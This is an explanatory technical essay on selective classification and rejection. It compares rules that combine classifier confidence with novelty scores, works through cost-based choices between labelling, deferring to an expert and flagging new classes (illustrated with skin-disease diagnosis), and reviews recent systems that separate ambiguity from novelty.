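The sum still has the lower area on every set, but its advantage on iNaturalist nearly disappears. This is reasonable evidence for the linear form when an engineer has a good density ratio and knows the costs. It is much weaker evidence for adding any available novelty score to confidence, and Franc and colleagues say they do not claim that the sum is the best choice for ordinary scores.

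The scale of the estimated ratio matters, as well as how it ranks inputs. On NINCO, the sum with the clean ratio scored 8.05 with the formula's weight and 6.67 with the best weight (lower is better). With the ratio learned from the mixture, the scores were 7.44 and 7.29. The clean ratio was more informative, but its scale was so far off that it did worse with the formula's weight, which is the one an engineer could use in practice.

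A worse failure occurred on CIFAR-10, which has ten known classes. With CIFAR-100 images as the novel inputs, POSCOD scored 8.93 and confidence scored 6.70. The best weight would have lowered POSCOD's score to 5.07, and the formula's own weight with a clean ratio gave 3.66. The form of the rule was therefore adequate here, and the failure came from the estimate based on the mixture. POSCOD beat confidence on the other five novel sets, scoring 0.37 against 4.57 on house numbers, for example.

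### Rare novelty and low stakes

Half of the unlabelled mixture was novel in the main POSCOD tests, but Franc and colleagues also tried smaller novel shares. The last column shows the best combination of confidence and an ordinary novelty score, selected using the test data.

| Novel test images | 10% novel | 20% novel | 50% novel | Best ordinary combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 17.20 | 13.91 | 5.88 | 16.01 |
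| NINCO | 12.41 | 12.68 | 7.29 | 11.75 |
| iNaturalist | 4.54 | 4.36 | 4.12 | 5.53 |
| Textures | 5.52 | 4.98 | 4.24 | 5.91 |
| OpenImage-O | 9.11 | 7.68 | 6.25 | 7.41 |

When 10% of the mixture is novel, POSCOD loses nearly all of its advantage over confidence on SSB-hard. It still does well on plants and textures, which are easier to tell from the known classes. At 20%, roughly the share of unlisted conditions in the skin data, it does worse than the best ordinary combination on two of the five sets.

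Even these figures may be too favourable. The values at 50% match those for rules tuned on the test data, although the caption describes the figures as achievable in practice. With the weight from the formula, POSCOD could do worse at the smaller shares.

The benefit also shrinks when accepting a novel input matters less. If novel acceptance has a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the area on SSB-hard is 8.44 for POSCOD and 8.43 for SIRC, and it would be about 9.0 for confidence alone. At a weight of 0.9, the areas are 9.97 for POSCOD, 20.13 for SIRC and about 25.8 for confidence alone. A designer who is mainly concerned about misclassifying known inputs has little reason to collect a mixture and fit a density ratio.

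### The 2026 retest

In March 2026, Li and colleagues retested the black-box rule alongside many other rejectors, using an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 and the DeiT-B vision transformer on ImageNet. Their "near" novel sets resemble the known classes, and their "far" sets do not. The areas are multiplied by 1,000.

| Rejector | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
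| Confidence | 202.6 | 368.1 | 241.4 | 98.2 |
| Black-box, L1 norm | 202.6 | 368.1 | 244.5 | 102.0 |
| Black-box, residual | 199.3 | 357.4 | 245.5 | 102.6 |
| SIRC, residual | 198.9 | 354.7 | 245.2 | 102.9 |

The large gains from 2023 did not reappear. The residual version of the black-box rule improved on confidence by 2% to 3% on CIFAR-100, and both versions were slightly worse than confidence on ImageNet. This isn't an exact replication, because the networks, test sets and penalties all differ from those of Narasimhan and colleagues, but it does show that the earlier gains do not automatically carry over to another network. Li and colleagues did not include POSCOD or the loss-based estimator in this comparison, so the retest applies only to novelty scores that stand in for a density ratio.

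Two cutoffs tuned on the test data did better. On CIFAR-100, the area with the best novelty score was 15% smaller than with confidence on the far sets, but only 3% smaller on the near sets. On ImageNet, the reductions were 21% and 6%. A novelty score helps least when an unfamiliar class looks like a familiar one, which is the case that most concerns dermatologists.

Oddly, judging by the areas, near novelty appears easier than far novelty on CIFAR-100 and harder on ImageNet. The size of the test sets may explain part of this. Since this measure counts every accepted novel image as an error, a larger novel set raises the area even if each image is easy to detect. In the benchmark used here, the far sets for CIFAR-100 include 70,000 handwritten digits, compared with 9,000 known test images. For ImageNet, the near sets are larger than the far sets.

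### Better estimates of label errors

The estimate of r(x), the other term in the sum, can also be improved. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real rejectors with a perfect ordering that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. With perfect ordering, a classifier that is right 80% of the time could accept 90% of inputs with an accuracy of 0.8/0.9, or about 89%. If its actual accuracy on the accepted 90% is 86%, the gap is 3 percentage points.

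They attribute the gap to five sources: inherently ambiguous labels, a classifier too simple for the task, a poor ranking of inputs, limited data, and practical problems such as imperfect training or a shift in the data. The list is more useful as a checklist than for calculating the gap. For example, if class 1 has a true probability of 0.1 everywhere and the classifier always outputs class 1, the printed formula for the second source, an overly simple classifier, gives zero even though the classifier is wrong 90% of the time.

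Rabanser and Papernot find that ordinary calibration does little to close the gap. Temperature scaling made the reported probabilities more accurate but didn't improve the ranking of inputs, while methods that used the network's features did. However, they study rejectors that rank inputs by a single confidence score. The plug-in rule combines two terms, and calibration still matters there because it affects the balance between them.

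Better training can help more than a better rejector. Li and colleagues also developed a training recipe, SURE+, which blends and distorts training images and averages the network's weights over the course of training. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With confidence as the only score, it reduced the area by 14% on the near sets and 15% on the far ones. The reduction on the near sets is about five times the gain from adding the best second cutoff to the ordinary network.

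Shin and Kim improve the ranking without retraining the classifier. Their method, Canary (October 2026), measures an image's distance from training images of the predicted class, using only the feature directions that vary least across the training data. It converts this distance and the softmax confidence to percentiles, then takes a weighted sum of their logarithms, with the weight chosen on ordinary images of known classes.

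The tests of Canary used five ImageNet networks, each with 77 sets of damaged, unusual or redrawn images. The measure is the area in excess of what a perfect ordering would achieve, multiplied by 1,000. Canary matched or beat confidence in 382 of the 385 cases and was at most 0.1 worse in the others. SIRC with the residual score matched or beat confidence in 289 cases and was up to 15.0 worse in the others.

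The average gain depended on how good the network's confidence already was. Canary lowered the excess area from 87.5 to 78.0 for EfficientNet-B4, where confidence was weakest, but only from 58.2 to 57.8 for a vision transformer with better confidence. Shin and Kim attribute this to overlap between the scores. A novelty score that performs well alone can therefore add very little when summed with confidence. For example, comparing an image with its predicted class instead of all classes raised the distance score's AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used it alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with confidence.

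All of the images in these tests still belong to known classes, so Canary's results show how well r(x) is estimated but not how well the rule handles novel inputs. Shin and Kim acknowledge that the method cannot catch an error when an image looks typical of the wrong class. For the same reason, it would probably miss a photograph of an unlisted disease that closely resembles eczema.

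## Should different reasons for rejecting lead to different responses?

Separate responses are worthwhile when the best response to an ambiguous input is a poor response to a novel one, and the system can tell the two apart well enough. The benefit is easy to calculate in theory, but nobody seems to have measured it for a classifier that faces both kinds of input.

The paper that derived the optimal rule was once titled *Learning to Reject Meets OOD Detection: Are All Abstentions Created Equal?*, according to Narasimhan's slides, *Knowing what you don't know*. Narasimhan and colleagues mention that a hard known input could go to an expert, such as a human labeller. But in their model, abstentions carry different penalties and all produce the same reject output, whether the input is known or novel. The survey by Hendrickx and colleagues separates the two reasons for rejecting but also uses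 one rejection symbol.

### What can happen after a rejection

If a photograph of a listed disease is ambiguous, more information may reveal the correct label. The clinic can ask a second dermatologist, take a sharper photograph or ask the patient about symptoms. If the disease is not on the list, choosing more carefully among the listed labels doesn't help. The system can fall back on a safe default, such as advising an examination in person without naming a disease. The clinic can also store the case, create a new label and retrain the classifier once it has enough examples.

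Either response can be wasteful when the input is of the other kind. A labeller who must choose from the same 26 conditions cannot name a 27th, and there is no need to investigate a possible new disease if the input is a blurred photograph of eczema.

### The rule for two responses

Suppose the system can output a label, ask a labeller, or flag the input as a possible new class. Asking costs a_k on a known input and a_n on a novel one, and flagging costs b_k and b_n. The costs of labelling are the same as before, so the expected costs per known input are:

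label: r(x) + c_n o(x)

ask: a_k + a_n o(x)

flag: b_k + b_n o(x)

The best action is the one with the lowest cost. Flagging is better than asking when

o(x) > (b_k − a_k)/(a_n − b_n),

provided that both differences are positive. This means that flagging costs more than asking on known inputs and less on novel ones. If one response were cheaper on both, the system would never need the other.

We can apply this to inputs A to D with a_k = 0.2, a_n = 0.4, b_k = 0.5, b_n = 0.1 and c_n = 1. Asking the labeller has some value on novel inputs here because they sometimes notice that no listed disease fits.

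| Input | r(x) | o(x) | Label | Ask | Flag | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.056 | 0.106 | 0.222 | 0.506 | label |
| B | 0.25 | 0.011 | 0.261 | 0.204 | 0.501 | ask |
| C | 0.02 | 2 | 2.02 | 1.00 | 0.70 | flag |
| D | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 | ask |

With these costs, the cutoff between asking and flagging is 0.3/0.3 = 1, so the system flags a rejected input if it is more likely to be novel than known.

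The conditional risk r(x) does not affect the choice between asking and flagging, because the system can make a label error only if it outputs a label. That choice is therefore a density-ratio test. Any score that ranks inputs correctly by novelty will work, even on the wrong scale, if the designer can tune the cutoff.

The best response also doesn't always match the apparent reason for rejection. If D certainly belonged to a known class, the system would label it, since its conditional risk of 0.15 is below the cost of asking. The chance that D is novel makes rejection the better choice, but because that chance is only 1 in 11, the system should ask about D rather than flag it. Similarly, the system should label an input with r(x) = 0.02 itself if the novelty odds are below 0.3, send it to the labeller if they are between 0.3 and 1, and flag it if they are above 1. A rule that flagged every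 input rejected for novelty would therefore flag many that should go to the labeller.

### The shape of the acceptance region

The system outputs a label when this costs less than both asking and flagging:

r(x) < a_k − (c_n − a_n) o(x)

r(x) < b_k − (c_n − b_n) o(x)

Two straight lines therefore bound the acceptance region on the plot of r(x) against o(x). With one response there was only one line, so a single linear score was enough.

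The second line does not always matter. For the costs above, the lines r = 0.2 − 0.6o and r = 0.5 − 0.9o cross at o = 1, where r would be −0.4. Conditional risk cannot be negative, so the first line alone determines which inputs get a label. A linear score, r(x) + 0.6 o(x), still works for that decision, and the novelty odds then determine the response to each rejected input.

Both lines matter when asking is less useful on novel inputs. If a_n rises to 0.9, the lines cross at o = 0.375 and r = 0.1625, so the acceptance region has a corner that real inputs can reach. Three inputs show the effect:

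| r(x) | o(x) | Label | Ask | Flag | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 | ask |
| 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.515 | 0.535 | label |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.56 | flag |

A score of the form r(x) + w o(x) would have to be lower for the middle input than for the other two, which is impossible because w would have to be both below 0.37 and above 0.48. The system can still use a single number to decide whether to output a label, such as the larger of the two amounts by which the loss from labelling exceeds the loss from each response, but that number is not linear in r(x) and o(x).

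The earlier case against independent cutoffs on r(x) and o(x) was for a system with a single response. With two responses, such cutoffs can be right in a limiting case, where the first line is flat and the second is vertical. The first is flat if a_n = c_n, so that asking saves nothing on a novel input. The second is nearly vertical if flagging is very costly on known inputs but saves far more on novel ones. For example, if a_k = 0.2, a_n = c_n = 100, b_k = 50 and b_n = 0, the system should label an input only if r(x) is below 0.2 and o(x) is below a value that stays between 0.498 and 0.5 whatever r(x) is. Cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.5 come very close to this rule. Under more ordinary costs, two cutoffs don't come close to the best rule, and cutoffs of 0.2 and 1 would again wrongly label input D.

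### Learning to defer

So far, the penalty for asking has been the same for every known input. Research on learning to defer drops this assumption by modelling the expert who receives the case. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* separates the expert's errors from the penalty for calling the expert. Without the term for the expert's errors, the problem becomes ordinary learning to reject.

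Let e(x) be the probability that the expert mislabels a known input that looks like x, and let f be the fee for a consultation. If every input is known, the system should defer when

r(x) > f + e(x).

Chow's rule is the special case in which the expert is equally reliable on every input. This is often unrealistic, because a photograph that is too blurred for the classifier may also be too blurred for a dermatologist. Suppose the a_k of 0.2 consists of a fee of 0.05 and an average expert error rate of 0.15. If the expert's error rate on inputs like B is 0.25, the expected loss is 0.304 for asking about B and 0.261 for labelling it. The system should now label B or, better still, request a new photograph if the loss from doing so is low enough.

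The expert's weakness on such inputs also affects flagging, because an a_k of 0.3 lowers the cutoff on the novelty odds from 1 to 0.67. Ambiguity can therefore influence the choice of response if it makes the expert less reliable.

In one experiment in Narasimhan's slides, the expert is a larger image classifier trained only on dogs. In another, it is trained on 10 of the 20 broad categories in CIFAR-100. Chow's rule doesn't account for what the expert was trained on, so it keeps sending the expert images outside its specialty and does worse as it defers more. A rule that also estimates the expert's chance of being right avoids much of this loss, but it needs examples with the expert's answers.

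The slides present deferral to an expert and abstention on novel inputs as separate problems, each with its own correction to Chow's rule. Combining them takes some care because deferring may not help with novel inputs. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes the standard setting as one in which an expert with fixed abilities chooses from the same list of classes as the classifier. An expert limited to that list is wrong about every novel input, so deferring those inputs doesn't prevent any errors. Letting the expert answer "none of these" can make deferring much more useful.

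Systems can also vary how much help they give the expert. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) extends the usual choice between predicting and deferring to cases where the AI gives the human expert guidance. The reason for rejection should also affect this guidance. Showing a dermatologist the two most likely labels probably helps when a photograph of a listed disease is ambiguous, but if the disease is unlisted, both labels are wrong and could mislead.

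### The case for a single response

A second response is worth adding only if it saves more than it costs to run. Compared with a system that can only label or ask, adding the option to flag saves

(a_n − b_n) o(x) − (b_k − a_k)

per known input wherever flagging is the best action and the old system would have asked. In the example this is 0.3 for inputs like C and nothing for the others.

The total depends on how common each kind of input is. Suppose that out of 1,000 known inputs, 747 look like A, 100 like B, 28 like C and 125 like D. With the original costs, the totals are:

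| Available actions | Cost per 1,000 known inputs |
|---|---|
| Label only | 193 |
| Label or ask | 157 |
| Label or flag | 156 |
| Label, ask or flag | 149 |

Most of the benefit comes from being able to reject at all. The second response lowers the cost by only another 4% to 5%. These figures are invented, and a larger gap between the costs of asking and flagging would make the second response more valuable. But a small clinic could reasonably decide that a separate procedure for suspected new diseases isn't worth setting up.

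The gain disappears if the same dermatologist examines every rejected case in the same way. Asking then incurs the same loss as flagging on either kind of input, and the dermatologist can decide what to do next after seeing the patient. This may work better than automatic sorting, because a person can often identify why a photograph is difficult when the classifier can't.

Confusing the two reasons also increases the loss. Flagging B instead of asking about it adds about 0.3 per known input, as much as correctly flagging C saves. If B-like inputs are much more common than C-like ones, even a modest rate of false flags can cancel the benefit.

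Many systems try to separate the reasons by estimating two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is ambiguity that would remain even with unlimited training data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Epistemic uncertainty, like distance from the training data, is only a rough substitute for the novelty odds. Standard estimates of the two also tend to rise and fall together. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of 0.75 to 0.84 between them for four common methods on five text datasets. This is partly because these methods calculate both estimates from the same predicted probabilities. *CRC-Router* (2026), a paper on routing medical cases, notes that entropy alone cannot distinguish an ambiguous input, a shift in the data and disagreement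 between models.

Even a system with separate symbols for ambiguity and novelty may give different reasons for rejecting the same input, depending on how it is set. In the conformal method of Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, a label remains if its p-value is above ε. Suppose the two labels have p-values of 0.15 and 0.04. At ε = 0.02 both remain and the method reports ambiguity, at 0.1 only the first remains and the method accepts it, and at 0.2 neither remains and the method reports novelty. Since ε controls both kinds of rejection, lowering it to reduce false reports of novelty can't reduce the number of ambiguous cases and may increase it.

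### Systems that separate the two reasons

Several recent systems detect ambiguity and novelty separately, but their tests mostly measure something other than the benefit of different responses.

Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty*, built two detectors for a forecasting model. The novelty detector measures how far an input lies from the training data in a compressed representation, and the ambiguity detector estimates the variance of the forecast error. The system rejects an input if either detector flags it, and every rejection carries the same fixed penalty. In a test that forecast 192 steps ahead, the mean absolute error fell from 0.234 without rejection to 0.223 with novelty rejection, 0.208 with ambiguity rejection and 0.201 with both. This supports using two detectors, but every rejection still leads to the same action.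 The comparison doesn't list the rejection rate for each version, so part of the improvement may come from rejecting more inputs.

Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, respond differently to the two reasons. Their system recognises facial expressions using five separately trained networks. If the networks disagree strongly, it rejects the image or sends it for human review. If they agree but are individually uncertain, it reports the expression as ambiguous. Otherwise it outputs a label. Inoshita and Ueno tested the system on an equal mix of ordinary faces and digitally damaged ones.

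When both methods rejected 70% of the damaged images, the new system kept 18.0% of the ambiguous ordinary faces, compared with 9.8% for confidence alone. Inoshita and Ueno call this a 1.8-fold improvement, but rejecting 70% of all images at random would have kept 30% of the ambiguous faces. The new system rejected 82% of them, a higher rate than for the damaged images it was meant to catch. The comparison also used only the cutoff on disagreement, so it tested one score against another rather than one score against two.

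Disagreement between the networks worked better on 176 images that contained no face, separating them from ordinary faces with an AUROC of 0.754. These images are closer to truly novel inputs than the damaged images, most of which still showed a listed expression. Confidence did better than disagreement for ordinary rejection, where the only aim is to avoid wrong labels. Inoshita and Ueno recommend separating the uncertainties only when the user needs to act differently on each, but they do not assign costs to those actions.

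Mukherjee and colleagues make the two uncertainty estimates less dependent on each other by training separate parts of a network on different targets. One part learns to predict the model's errors, and the other learns how much human annotators disagree or how varied the valid answers are. The correlation between the estimates fell to between 0.05 and 0.08. They then divided 500 questions into four groups, each with its own response:

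| Epistemic uncertainty | Aleatoric uncertainty | Response | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | accept | 119 | 76% |
| High | Low | collect training data | 136 | 66% |
| Low | High | human review | 127 | 83% |
| High | High | abstain or escalate | 118 | 60% |

The system spreads the questions much more evenly over the four groups than a standard method, which placed 79% of them in the low-low and high-high groups. But an even spread is weak evidence that the responses are right, because two random scores split near their medians would also produce one. The accuracies are more informative, and they show that the system sends its most accurate group to human reviewers while accepting a less accurate one. If it had accepted the review group instead, it would have given about 22 wrong answers rather than 29 and answered eight more questions automatically.

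*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) gives similar guidelines for a different reason. It says that reviewers should see ambiguous inputs, even when the model usually predicts the correct label, because people may disagree about what that label is. That makes sense for deciding whether a comment is offensive, but less sense for diagnosing a skin disease, where there is normally a fact to discover and the main concern is the harm from a wrong label.

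Standard tests of rejection can't settle which response is best. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a study of models that control robots, points out that rejecting ambiguous inputs lowers the error rate on the accepted ones, just as rejecting unfamiliar inputs does. So a lower error rate doesn't show that a score has identified missing knowledge. A test that compares responses also has to measure what happens after rejection, including the mistakes of whoever takes over.

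The closest measurement of the gain from matching the response to the reason comes from software agents rather than classifiers. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model agent on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The agent samples several interpretations of the customer's request. If they lead to different actions, it asks the customer what they want. If the best action is unclear even under a single interpretation, it looks up facts, such as the details of a reservation.

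| Available responses | Average success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the customer only | 25.15% | 23.20 |
| Look up facts only | 22.85% | 30.70 |
| Both, chosen by a prompted model | 25.75% | 23.39 |
| Both, chosen by type of uncertainty | 28.17% | 21.33 |

Choosing the response by the type of uncertainty gave the highest success rate and the fewest steps. The gain in success rate over asking alone was small, about three of the 115 shop tasks and two of the 50 airline tasks. On the airline tasks, looking up facts alone did slightly better than choosing by type. Choosing by type also had the highest average on a second benchmark, at 29.00% against 24.83% for asking alone and 26.27% for looking up facts alone. Neither kind of uncertainty in these tests corresponds to a class missing from the training data, so the gain may be quite different for a classifier that has to choose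 between asking an expert and flagging a new disease.
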